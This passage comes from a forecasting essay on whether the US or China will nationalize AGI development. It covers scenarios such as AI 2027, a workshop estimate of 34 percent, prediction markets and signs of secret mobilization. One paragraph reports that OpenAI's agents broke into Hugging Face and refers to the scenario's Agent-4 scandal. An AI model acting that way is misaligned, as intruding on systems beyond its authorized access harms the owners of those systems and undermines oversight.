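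The November merger depends on executives not resisting. AI 2027 explains in a note that they file no lawsuits and accept token payments for their chips because they get a place in the combined project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a study of how to make such a project safer if it happens, describes a similar legal route. The president would use the Defense Production Act to compel contracts and control who gets computing power, which could in effect ban frontier training elsewhere. But Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without Congress or the courts. If even one large company sued, the merger could take far longer than a month. Anthropic's behavior in 2026 gives little indication of whether companies would resist, since it complied with the June export controls but fought the Pentagon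 in court.

Without the theft, DeepCent would have been further behind in October, and the committee would have had less reason to fear slowing down. If the whistleblower had not leaked, there might have been no committee to vote. Since one employee's decision can change the form of state control, there is good reason not to rely on any single version of the scenario.

### The predictions so far

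The table compares the dated predictions about governments, and the undated claim about soft nationalization, with what had happened by December 4, 2026.

| Prediction | Predicted date | Position on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China begins to nationalize AI research (AI 2027) | Mid-2026 | No public sign of it |
| The Pentagon expands its contracts with the leading lab (AI 2027) | Late 2026 | Agreements with four labs came early, in July 2025 |
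| Washington turns somber and debates a Manhattan Project (Situational Awareness) | 2026–27 | Partly true: a commission proposed one in 2024, and 2026 brought alarm |
| A government project is underway (Situational Awareness) | Late 2026 to 2028 | None announced, but the period has only begun |
| Control grows by stages (soft nationalization) | None | Partly true: reviews and export controls arrived in June, but the controls lasted 18 days |
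| China steals a leading American model (AI 2027) | February 2027 | Not yet due, and no proven theft |
| Officials join a committee that oversees the leading lab (AI 2027) | October 2027 | Not yet due; the September accord gave officials no seats |

The scenario seems most clearly wrong about China centralizing its AI development. Chinese companies are still competing with one another and releasing their models, although Beijing could have started a centralized project in secret. The scenario was more accurate about the gap between the US and China. It put DeepCent, its fictional Chinese company, six months behind, and most estimates put real Chinese models four to eight months behind on demanding tasks.

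Soft nationalization fits the events of 2026 best, partly because its proponents predicted the least. They expected government control to grow through the use of particular powers, which describes the June measures well. They did not stress that officials might drop a measure as quickly as they had imposed it.

The closest real event to the Agent-4 scandal was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened 15 months earlier than the scandal does in the scenario. OpenAI published its own report without being prompted by a whistleblower, and the White House responded with the voluntary accord. In the scenario, 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem when the government steps in. In a poll last May and June, only 6 percent of voters put it among their top two issues, so the president was under much less pressure. The real agents were also much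 less capable than Agent-4, which might explain the milder response equally well.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have revised their scenario since July 2025, when it had the Pentagon begin contracting directly with OpenBrain in late 2026. In the current text, the Pentagon scales up its contracts instead, presumably because the real contracts came earlier than they had predicted. That July, they also pushed back their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by a year and a half, though they still treated 2027 as a serious possibility.

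If everything after that point were delayed by the same amount, the Oversight Committee would first meet in April 2029, three months after the next president takes office. The new president might never have dealt with the lab's leaders and might choose different advisers, so even a modest delay in the technology could change how the government responds.

AI 2027 also cites Kokotajlo's earlier scenario from August 2021, acknowledging that it got many things wrong but noting that it predicted sweeping controls on chip exports more than a year before ChatGPT. That scenario correctly forecast a government decision, but one success is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting such decisions.

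### Do officials act too neatly?

Real governments are seldom as orderly as the ones in these scenarios. In AI 2027, most of OpenBrain's staff get security clearances within two months, officials have contingency plans ready, and the president merges six companies' projects within about a month. Leslie Groves moved about as fast in 1942, but he was buying land and signing contractors in wartime, and didn't have to close some of the country's most valuable companies.

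AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. That should have caught some implausible decisions. But people in an exercise about AI are already focused on AI, while a real president may spend the crucial week on a war or a budget. The scenario does include some government blunders. Security improves too late to prevent the theft of an OpenBrain model, and slow purchasing delays the Pentagon's use of the company's models. Aschenbrenner also expects mistakes. He predicts that officials will be "incredibly late and hamfisted," though he still expects them to reach the right answer.

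A more serious worry is that these stories could help cause the race they describe. Officials who read that China will nationalize its labs and steal American models may start a project to get ahead of it, which would give China a reason to do what the story predicted. Katzke and Futerman give a similar warning in "The Manhattan Trap." AI 2027 responds that it aimed for accuracy, was not making recommendations, and does not endorse many of the choices in either ending, though it does favor slowing down over racing. It also encourages competing scenarios, with thousands of dollars in prizes planned for the best ones.

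That reply is fair as far as the authors' intentions go, but readers may still act on a vivid story despite a disclaimer. The reply is also harder for Aschenbrenner to make. He says that his main claim is descriptive, but he spends much of the essay arguing that a government project is the only sane choice and that an earlier start would be better. An official who accepted his prediction would have a reason to start a project before anyone had shown that China was racing.

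## What odds do forecasters and markets give?

Detailed scenarios of how a government might take control of AGI don't show how likely that is. The most careful estimate comes from the 2025 workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, where 11 participants put the chance of a state-led project at 34 percent on average, assuming that a developer in the United States builds the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035. Forecasts on public sites range from 8 to 78 percent for questions that sound similar but often describe different events.

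### Eleven people and three hours

Anderson-Samways and Delaney listed 82 possible participants and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters, and the other five were experts on American AI policy whose experience included the Pentagon, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and two AI companies. The group met online for three hours and followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which combines expert judgments without requiring anyone to agree.

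Participants first entered their estimates and reasons without seeing anyone else's. They then read the others' pseudonymous answers and studied data on past innovations. After a discussion, they gave final estimates, which averaged 34 percent.

The question used the two-part test, so the answer would be no if the government bought AIR-10 a month after a company finished it. Three participants thought a purchase like that was more likely than a state-led project. The chance that the government gets its own copy by some route is therefore higher than 34 percent.

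The forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent. People who have worked in government may know better what it can do, or they may overrate its importance. Both groups were small, so one or two people could also account for much of the gap.

Each participant also gave a range that they were 90 percent sure would contain the estimate of a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information. On average, the ranges ran from 11 to 61 percent. The two participants with the lowest final estimates set their upper limits at 35 and 40 percent, so even they did not rule out the group's average. Three other ways of combining the estimates gave broadly similar results, but Anderson-Samways and Delaney warn that the real uncertainty could be wider, because only two studies support the accuracy of this family of methods over such long periods.

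### Which kind of project?

The participants divided the 34 percent among five forms of state-led project. The table gives some of their reasons.

| Form | Chance | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more labs | 14% | The government would not have to pick a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| One private contractor | 9% | Companies would gain money and legal protection | Congress would have to pay, and can be slow |
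| Government lab | 4% | Officials could ban private AGI research and hire the staff | Government labs are far behind in chips and talent |
| Nationalization partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster could call for quick action | Staff might resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion of one lab | 3% | It would be a fast answer to an adversary's breakthrough | Companies already want to build AIR-10 |

The consortium and willing-contractor scenarios together account for 23 of the 34 points. Two participants pointed out that the consortium leads partly because its category is much broader than the others.

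One participant thought a consortium might need only coordination, not public money. Such a consortium could still be Manhattan-scale if it pooled most of the country's chips. But a contract with a single lab might be far smaller, and the workshop did not ask about size, so the chance that a Manhattan-scale project builds the first AIR-10 must be lower than 34 percent.

If a state-led project did build AIR-10 first, participants saw a 46 percent chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control it:

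0.34 × 0.46 ≈ 16 percent

That leaves about 18 percent for a project under a civilian agency. Four participants thought national security would be the main motive and would determine which agency ran the project, and three cited the Pentagon's large budget. In favor of a civilian agency, one noted that military control could exclude the foreign researchers on whom the labs depend, and that the Energy Department has more supercomputers. Historical cases suggest 77 percent for military or intelligence control, but Anderson-Samways and Delaney calculated that figure too late to show it to the group.

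### How often has the state been in charge?

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases that gives a starting probability. Nobody knows which past technologies AIR-10 most resembles, so Anderson-Samways and Delaney used five classes covering 35 American innovations. They counted how often a project in each class would have passed the two-part test.

| Reference class | Possible similarity to AIR-10 | Share state-led |
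|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of GDP | Very expensive | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | Difficult, with an uncertain payoff | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Able to do great good or harm | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | Useful in many industries | 40% |
| Past AI developments | The same field | 23% |

Participants could weight the classes with an online tool. With equal weights, the tool gave a 59 percent chance of a state-led project, with a range of 21 to 88 percent. A simple average of the five shares would be 52 percent. The results differ because the tool estimates how much each feature changes the odds, then applies those effects to AIR-10.

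The megaproject class is probably the most misleading of the five today. Governments used to lead very expensive projects partly because few companies could afford them, but Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend about 20 times this class's 0.1 percent threshold in 2026. Yet participants cited megaprojects more often than any other class when explaining why the data had changed their estimates. Past AI developments seem to be a better guide, but 23 percent could be too low because most of them were much cheaper than today's models and gave the government less reason to want control.

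An exploratory analysis of an earlier list by Anderson-Samways found a lower overall rate. The US government controlled about 28 percent of 27.5 major innovations since the 1880s, where control meant making at least half of the important decisions. (The count isn't a whole number because several developers share the credit for some technologies.) The rate was 35 percent during the world wars and the Cold War, and 19 percent at other times. It was 38 percent among eight expensive projects and 24 percent among the rest.

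On these figures, a forecaster who expects a new cold war with China should start from a higher rate than one who expects peace. But the wartime rate is based on only about five state-controlled innovations, and it depends heavily on which moment counts as the invention. The analysis classified the airplane as private, for example, although manufacturers later built huge numbers of airplanes on government orders. Both counts draw on Anderson-Samways's work, so neither independently confirms the other.

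### The discussion changed few minds

Most of the participants' doubts about a state-led project concerned the government's speed and willingness. Four thought the government would rather support private companies than lead, because it believes in markets or lacks expertise. Four worried that AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government had a plan. One doubted that officials would spend enough to compete with the frontier labs. Another thought that faster AI research would not get officials' attention, and that they would wait for a more dramatic capability.

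The main argument on the other side was fear of China, which three participants cited. If officials believed China was about to match or overtake the United States, they could find the will and the money. One participant added that the government has often led risky technological projects, though less often since the Cold War.

Events in 2026 have mostly fitted the doubters' account. The government asked for early access to models and briefly restricted two of them, but it left their development to the companies. However, there has been no proven Chinese breakthrough, so the argument that fear of China would prompt a project hasn't been tested.

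Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates because of the historical data, but the changes were generally small. Initial estimates predicted final ones with an R² of 0.9, meaning they accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the final estimates. The small size of the changes is better evidence than the R² that people largely kept their views, because R² would have been 1 even if everyone had added 20 points.

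Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that the question is very hard and that policymakers should prepare for both state-led and private development. The three-hour workshop may also have been too short, or participants may have disagreed about matters no workshop could settle, such as who will be president in 2033.

### What the forecasting sites asked

Metaculus collects probabilities from volunteers and scores them for accuracy. Manifold and Polymarket are markets where prices reflect what traders will stake on an outcome, using play money on Manifold and real money on Polymarket. The questions on these sites fall into four groups.

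Some questions ask whether a project will begin. Metaculus' *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* asks for a date. Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*, taken from a set of forecasting questions by the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, counts any of three events: an investment of at least $10 billion in a single project, a forced merger of labs, or the nationalization of a lab worth over $10 billion.

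Manifold's question *U.S. Congress approves funding for Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* was only about money and required Congress to approve $50 billion to $100 billion or more by June 30, 2025.

Nationalization is the most popular subject. Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* is about whether a nationalized organization will develop AGI first. Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* covers only whether the government will take ownership or control of a leading lab. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* and Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) both separate "soft" from "hard" nationalization. The newest figure comes from CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?*, which tracks a Manifold market.

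Other markets concern a minority government stake. Manifold's *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta*, which also includes xAI, and the Polymarket question in Orrery's *Will the US federal government take a stake in OpenAI?* both cover 2026.

Most of the figures in the next table predate this year's security incidents and should be read as history.

| Source | Event | Date of figure | Forecasters | Forecast |
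|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Manhattan or Apollo project toward AGI begins | Dec 2024 | 71 | Median date May 2028 |
| Metaculus | A nationalized organization builds the first AGI | Dec 2024 | 69 | 12% |
| Manifold | Congress funds an AI Manhattan Project by June 2025 | Jan, then Feb and Apr 2025 | 10 in Apr | 32%, then 8% |
| Manifold | US takes over a major lab before 2029 | Sept 2025 | 9 | 23% |
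| Manifold | Soft nationalization of any frontier company by Jan 2030 | Sept 2025 | 9 | 78% |
| Manifold | Hard nationalization of any frontier company by Jan 2030 | Sept 2025 | 9 | 47% |
| Metaculus | Soft / hard nationalization by Jan 2030 | Nov 2025 | 2 | 75% / 40% |
| Manifold | US owns at least 5% of a leading AI company by 2026 | Dec 2025 | 7 | 10% |
| Manifold | US or China has a public AI Manhattan Project by 2030 | Dec 2025 and Apr 2026 | 7 | 77% both times |
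| Orrery | US takes a stake in OpenAI by the end of 2026 | May 2026 | – | 13% |
| CoinRithm | A top US lab is nationalized by 2030 | June 2026 | 39 | 65% |

Anderson-Samways and Delaney also cite Metaculus forecasters, who in 2025 gave a 13 percent chance that a "government project" would develop transformative AI.

### Different events under similar names

Metaculus forecasters gave a 12 percent chance that a nationalized organization would build the first AGI, compared with the workshop's 34 percent. The estimates are much closer for similar events. Two of the workshop's forms clearly involve a nationalized developer, a government lab and a takeover partway through, and together they add up to 8 percent. Most of the other 26 percentage points went to consortia and contractors, in which the labs could stay private. The comparison is rough because AGI and AIR-10 are different thresholds and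 the Metaculus question would also count a Chinese state developer.

The next table applies four sets of criteria to some imaginary events.

| Event | Workshop's state-led project | Manifold's soft nationalization | Manifold's hard nationalization | Public AI Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Pentagon contract controls one lab's training, and the lab delivers the first AIR-10 | Yes | Possibly | No | Only at $10 billion or more |
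| The government buys a finished AIR-10 | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Officials sit permanently in a lab with broad oversight, and the law imposes strict cybersecurity rules | No | Yes | No | No |
| The public receives exactly half of a lab's shares | No | Only with another form of control | No, because it is not a majority | Unclear |
| A new $10 billion federal lab comes second | No | No | No | Yes |

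The first row shows how a state-led project could succeed without any nationalization. The third shows how traders could be right about soft nationalization even if companies still decided what to build. Manifold counts soft nationalization when the government has any two of three kinds of control, over management, operations or finance, and one measure is enough to establish each kind. For example, mandatory cybersecurity rules that go beyond the industry norm would count as control over operations.

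The 18 days of export controls on Anthropic arguably met that category too, since the government had to approve foreign users. The company had no permanent government overseers or federal shareholders, so June's controls fell one category short of soft nationalization. The proposed 5 percent government stake in OpenAI would be too small to meet the financial category, which requires more than a quarter of the voting shares unless the company must also share its profits or give the government a veto.

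Another Manifold question, *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized in the US?*, resolves yes if the government or leading news networks use the word "nationalization," but President Trump prefers "partnership." The question also excludes relationships like those between the Pentagon and its contractors. The workshop would have counted such a relationship if the contract gave the government enough control.

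The Genesis Mission shows why the size limits matter. Trump's order launching it invoked the Manhattan Project, and Scientific American compared it to Apollo in the headline *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*. Someone judging a question about a "Manhattan/Apollo project" by its wording might therefore answer yes. In July 2026, the White House announced commitments that brought Genesis to about half the $10 billion that Carlini's question requires (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The commitments include research awards, datasets and facilities from more than 15 agencies, so they look more like the scattered grants that his question excludes than a single project. They are at most a tenth of what the congressional funding question required.

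### Few traders and distant deadlines

Definitions don't explain every disagreement. In September 2025, traders on the same site gave a 23 percent chance that the government would take over a major lab before 2029, and a 47 percent chance of hard nationalization by January 1, 2030. If both numbers described the same event, the chance of it happening during 2029, given that it had not happened earlier, would be:

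(0.47 − 0.23) ÷ (1 − 0.23) ≈ 31 percent

The annual rate before then would be only about 8 percent. A sudden rise is possible because a new president takes office in January 2029, but each market had nine traders, and a simpler explanation is that the markets attracted a few different people who disagreed. Manifold also counts any company whose models pass certain size and cost thresholds as a frontier company, which includes more companies than the leading labs.

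Manifold reports that its prices are within four percentage points of the true probability on average. That average covers the whole site, so it offers little reassurance about a question with seven traders. The five prices on Carlini's question, for deadlines from 2026 to 2030, were the same in April 2026 as in December 2025. Something relevant likely happened in those months, so traders had probably stopped paying attention. The deadline labels are also confusing. If "by 2026" meant before that year began, its 8 percent price should have fallen to zero by April.

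Prices can also stay wrong because traders who bet against them may wait years for a payout. Suppose that in June 2026 a market put the chance of nationalization by the end of 2030 at 65 percent, and a trader thought it was 50 percent. She could pay 35 for a claim that would pay 100 if no lab was nationalized. By her estimate the claim was worth 50, so her expected gain was 43 percent, or about 8 percent a year over four and a half years. If she was trading play money and could bet on questions closing the next week, she might not bother.

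Because there are so few traders, news moves some prices quickly. The market on nationalizing a top lab was at 42 percent in both January and February 2025, according to Manifold, and had risen to 65 percent by June 19, 2026. By then Trump had talked about taking stakes in AI companies, and Anthropic's models were offline because of the export controls. The controls ended 11 days later, so the 65 percent may reflect an unusually tense week.

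The odds of a federal stake in OpenAI moved even more. Orrery put them at 13 percent on May 18, with only about $3,000 on offer. Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* reported a jump from 14 to 64 percent within days in early June, driven mostly by statements rather than legislation.

### From 34 percent to 20

The workshop's 34 percent applies only if a developer in the United States builds AIR-10 by the end of 2035. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of this is 60 percent:

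0.60 × 0.34 ≈ 20 percent

This is the overall chance that an American state-led project builds the first AIR-10 by then. Applying the same 60 percent to the workshop's average range gives about 7 to 37 percent. Someone 90 percent sure that AIR-10 will arrive in the United States by 2035 would get 31 percent.

The 34 percent chance of state leadership should also depend on when AIR-10 is expected. Several participants argued that if it arrived in 2028, the government would have had little time to take charge. The 34 percent average could combine, for example, a 20 percent chance if AIR-10 came early with a 48 percent chance if it came late. In that case, multiplying by 34 percent would give too high an estimate for someone who expects AIR-10 very soon.

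A project can also start and lose. The Metaculus forecasters' dates from December 2024, with probability spread evenly between their published quarter points, imply about a 68 percent chance that a Manhattan or Apollo project would begin by the end of 2035. That is compatible with the 20 percent above if such a project had about a 30 percent chance of building AIR-10 first in the United States by then:

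0.68 × 0.30 ≈ 20 percent

A forecaster could reasonably expect a government project to begin and still bet on a private lab to reach AGI first. A project could also be enormous without being state-led.

### Which forecasts have come due?

The congressional funding question is the clearest test so far. On January 31, 2025, four days after Nvidia's shares fell over DeepSeek, traders on Manifold gave a 32 percent chance that Congress would approve the required funding by the end of June. By February 23, they gave it 8 percent. Congress passed no such law. In July, after the deadline, it gave the Energy Department $150 million for AI, less than a three-hundredth of the minimum the question required.

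The 8 percent price was closer to the outcome than the 32 percent price, but the early buyers may have been betting on a different event, because the question originally had no dollar figure. Its creator settled on $50 billion to $100 billion in late January, after a trader asked whether a $100 million contract would count. The same trader pointed out that the original Manhattan Project was secret until the United States used the bomb. The creator decided to judge by what was public at the deadline, so a secret program would have counted as a no.

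Three traders had also put a 10 percent chance on an American lab being nationalized for the first time in 2025, which did not happen. The Metaculus forecast of a Manhattan or Apollo project has no single deadline, but some of the dates it covers have passed. In December 2024, its forecasters put a quarter of the probability on dates before October 7, 2025, another quarter between then and May 2028, and 18.5 percent on after 2049 or never.

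No government had announced an AGI project by December 4, 2026. Spreading the probability evenly within the second quarter, about 36 percent of the total had fallen on dates now past. Without any other change of view, the chance of a launch by May 2028 would drop from 50 percent to:

(0.50 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36) ≈ 22 percent

Correcting only for the time that has passed would move the median date to about the end of 2035. Actual forecasters would also take account of DeepSeek, the security incidents and the midterms.

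The questions about federal stakes run until December 31. The longer forecasts also remain open, and the failure of near-term events to happen so far is weak evidence about them, because anyone who gave every such event a low chance would have done well. The workshop's estimate may never be tested. It applies only if an American developer builds a system that makes research ten times faster by the end of 2035, and a panel of experts would probably have to judge whether a system had done so.

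## What would show that a government is mobilizing?

A forecast for 2035 could take nine years to test, but a government that began an AGI project would leave evidence much sooner. It would need money, chips, electricity and people, and it could hardly gather all of them unnoticed. But much of what looks like evidence also appears when there is no project.

### What makes a sign useful

A useful sign appears early, is common when a government is mobilizing, and is rare when it isn't. Suppose the chance that a government is mobilizing is 10 percent, or 100 in 1,000. The table compares two signs, using invented numbers. Each appears in 60 percent of mobilizations, but the first appears in only 10 percent of other cases and the second in 50 percent.

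| | First sign | Second sign |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilizations that show it | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Other cases that show it | 90 of 900 | 450 of 900 |
| Chance of mobilization if the sign appears | 60 of 150, or 40% | 60 of 510, or 12% |
| Chance of mobilization if it doesn't | 40 of 850, or 5% | 40 of 490, or 8% |

The first sign quadruples the probability, and the second barely changes it. The same calculation for the first sign, written as a formula, is:

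(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 40 percent

Speeches about winning the AI race and uses of the phrase "Manhattan Project" are at best like the second sign. By September 2026 the phrase was common enough for Gibbons to write a critique of its use. Malmgren (2026) used it that month in the headline *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* announces that America is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win it. The initiatives it lists include faster permits for data centers, technology exports and a competition for schoolchildren.

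Two independent signs like the first would raise the probability from 10 to 80 percent. But if the government placed a priority order for chips and Nvidia's other customers then complained of late deliveries, both signs would come from the same decision, so an observer who counted each at full strength would be overconfident.

Some reliable signs of mobilization come too late. Congressional leaders gave the atomic bomb project its "blank check" in February 1944, 14 months after Roosevelt approved the full plans. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about elevenfold in 14 months.

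### Flerov and the missing papers

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, according to The New York Review of Books.

Flerov had a personal reason to look, because he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. Physicists abroad would normally have responded to such a result. Igor Golovin, a colleague of Soviet program leader Igor Kurchatov, later said the complete lack of an American response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes his remark from a book by the physicist Herbert York.

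The silence was informative because physicists had been publishing freely. In an interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the historian David Holloway explains that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published a paper on how much uranium a chain reaction needs. Two Soviet physicists used it to calculate that a bomb would take about 10 kilograms.

Suppose Flerov had started with a 20 percent chance of a secret American project. He might have thought silence 90 percent likely if there was one, and 15 percent likely if there wasn't, since the war could have moved physicists to other work. These numbers are invented too:

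(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 60 percent

Flerov could not tell from the missing papers how big the project was. American physicists began holding back fission papers in 1940, mostly by agreement among themselves, when the government was spending very little on the research. Anyone who inferred a crash program then would have been more than a year early. By the time Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942, Roosevelt had approved production.

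Flerov had already failed to persuade his colleagues and Soviet officials. He warned Stalin in a letter that if the West built a bomb, there would be no time to decide who was guilty of abandoning the Soviet work. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. By then Moscow had much better evidence in the British MAUD report, which a spy had sent in October 1941, but nobody had acted on that either. So a government may not respond even when someone reads the signs correctly.

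Flerov's clue, a lack of publications, would be nearly useless for American AI today. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, note that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training data in 2020 and that Google published research on how models improve with size in 2022, but they describe public disclosure about AI development now as minimal. Labs have good commercial reasons to keep secrets from one another, so they would probably publish little whether or not the government was mobilizing. If they published little in 95 percent of mobilizations and 90 percent of other cases, their silence would raise a 10 percent probability of mobilization to less than 11 percent.

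An end to open model releases would be a better clue in China, where leading companies still let anyone download their models. One company might stop because it wants to charge for its best work, but if DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all stopped in the same month, a government order would be a much more plausible explanation.

### Money and priority orders

A law funding multiyear contracts for AGI, as the 2024 commission proposed, would be a strong and public sign of mobilization. Money for AI in general is weaker evidence. The Genesis Mission, for example, has more than $5 billion in federal commitments. But 虎嗅网's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the Energy Department spread its first awards over 278 projects, about 60 percent of them led by universities. A crash program would more likely concentrate its money on a few teams.

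Congress can also appropriate money in secret. Officials publish the total for US intelligence, which has recently been roughly $100 billion a year, so Congress could not hide a full Manhattan-scale program costing $130 billion a year there. It could hide more in the Pentagon's budget. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that the administration wants a record $1.5 trillion for the Defense Department. Outside budget analysts would probably notice a full program, which would take almost 9 percent of that, but they could easily miss a first year at $10 billion, which would take less than 1 percent.

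The Defense Production Act produces many false alarms. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned it into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. The Trump administration used or prepared to use the act at least three times in 2026:

- On April 20, Trump authorized the Energy Department to offer loans, purchase commitments and other aid for coal, oil, gas, the electricity grid and large energy projects, according to Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action*.
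- In June, during the war with Iran, he invoked it for munitions. Edwards (2026), in *Michael Cadenazzi*, explains that manufacturers would coordinate with the Pentagon through voluntary agreements.
- The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule due for publication on December 4, sets out how the department can put energy orders first and allocate supplies.

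None of these measures orders a company to train an AI model or supply chips for one. The April measures are ordinary industrial policy that uses loans and purchase commitments to help companies produce more. The Interior rule covers priority orders, but only for energy, and it follows rules the Energy Department already had. An AGI project would need a lot of power, so officials could use the rule for one, but its existence is not evidence that they plan to.

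A DX rating for AI training would be much stronger evidence. The government could classify the purpose of the work, but a supplier has to know that an order is rated to put it first. Nvidia or a cloud company would then have to make other customers wait, and some of them would complain.

A voluntary agreement under the act, like the munitions agreements but covering frontier training, could be an early sign of a consortium of labs. The workshop participants thought a consortium was the most likely form of state-led project. Rival labs that pooled their work would worry about antitrust law, and companies that follow a voluntary agreement get some protection from antitrust suits. A request for an antitrust exemption is less informative, because technology companies have already asked for one and say they want it for safety, according to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier.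 Point It at Cancer* (2026).

### Chips, power and people

The wartime bomb programs needed uranium, which was harder to hide than physics papers. Holloway recounts that Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to keep the world's supply in Western hands, and that Soviet intelligence knew the Americans were withholding uranium from the Soviet Union. When Stalin began his own crash program, he needed so much uranium that about 200,000 people were eventually mining it in Eastern Europe.

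Chips and electricity are the closest equivalents for AI. Outsiders can track them through satellite photographs, utility filings and delivery times reported by chip buyers. But four American companies are already building enormous data centers, so another one is weak evidence of a government project. It would be stronger evidence if officials reserved a large block of computing power and decided which model to train on it.

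Townhall reports that AI developers have pledged $2.4 billion in computing power to the Genesis Mission. This is the closest thing to mobilization so far, but it is for scientific research and amounts to less than 2 percent of what a Manhattan-scale program would spend in its peak year. The White House has also dropped data centers from its list of critical technologies, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR*. A government about to take over data centers would have little reason to do that, so the change is slight evidence against mobilization.

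Security clearance requirements would show up in job advertisements, and secure buildings would show up in planning records and local news. A few cleared employees would be weak evidence of mobilization, because Anthropic's models already run on classified systems and need cleared staff to support them. It would be much stronger evidence if everyone who trained a lab's best model needed a clearance, or if the lab moved its training team to a guarded site.

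Researchers might also disappear from public work. Flerov looked at journals, and someone today could check whether well-known researchers still speak at conferences, post about their work and list an employer. Individual researchers often change jobs or go quiet. But if dozens of senior people from rival labs did so within a few months, and none would name a new employer, a merger of their teams under government direction would explain it better than ordinary hiring.

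Travel limits are hard to interpret because governments impose them for several reasons. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials may have wanted to protect secrets, or they may have feared that the United States would arrest someone to use as a bargaining chip. They could fear such an arrest even if China had no state AGI project.

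### Where the signs stand

The next table shows the status of each sign on December 4, 2026. "Not found" means no public report of the sign turned up, which does not prove the sign was absent.

| Sign | United States | Source | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiyear contracts or large appropriations for AGI | Not found; over $5 billion for AI in science | 虎嗅网 | Not found; $6.2 billion of state money for data centers by June 2024 | The 2024 commission's report |
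| DX rating or priority orders for AI training | Not found; the Defense Production Act served energy and munitions | Mondaq, CBS News | Not found | – |
| Reserved chips and power | $2.4 billion in computing, pledged for science | Townhall | Not found | – |
| Clearances and secure sites for frontier research | Not found | – | Not found | – |
| Merged lab teams | Not found | – | Not found | – |
| Researchers leaving public work | Not found | – | Not found | – |
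| Fall in publication | Yes, but companies have commercial reasons | Fist and colleagues | No general halt; DeepSeek released a new model in September | Franzen |
| Travel limits on staff | Not found | – | Advice to avoid the United States, 2025 | Wall Street Journal |

Most of the signs seen so far in the United States are ones we would expect even without a project. Officials have also said that private companies will stay in charge. When the Justice Department announced its AI task force in November, the attorney general said development would "continue to be powered by American innovators," according to Engadget. Such statements are also weak evidence, since a government planning a takeover might say the same until it acted.

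China's column has fewer entries partly because its government publishes less. A lack of reports about a Chinese laboratory is therefore weaker evidence against mobilization than a lack of reports about an American one.

### How secrecy hides a real program

Secrecy makes the absence of a sign less reassuring. Suppose a government hides its work so well that the first sign in the earlier example appears in only 15 percent of mobilizations instead of 60 percent. Not seeing the sign would then lower the probability of mobilization from 10 percent to only 9.5 percent, instead of to 5 percent.

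The Manhattan Project stayed secret with 125,310 workers because most of them didn't know what they were making. The number of people who understand the purpose matters more than the size of the payroll. If each of them independently had a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among n people would be:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of a leak is 86 percent a year for 2,000 people but only 22 percent for 250. Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines a few hundred core researchers at a secure site, which would be few enough to keep the secret for a while.

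An AGI project might also need less construction than the Manhattan Project, which had to build factories that nobody could mistake for ordinary businesses. A government today could take over existing data centers, and satellite images would then show nothing new. Customers might not notice either. Townhall cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40 percent of their computing power to run their models for users, so officials could redirect much of the rest without slowing those services.

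Such a takeover would be harder to keep secret for long in the United States. Public companies must tell their shareholders about events that greatly affect the business, and a company forced to give up its computing power could sue. Hastings-Woodhouse's design would also require a public step, because she wants Congress to give an expert board legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models, though officials in a hurry could skip that step.

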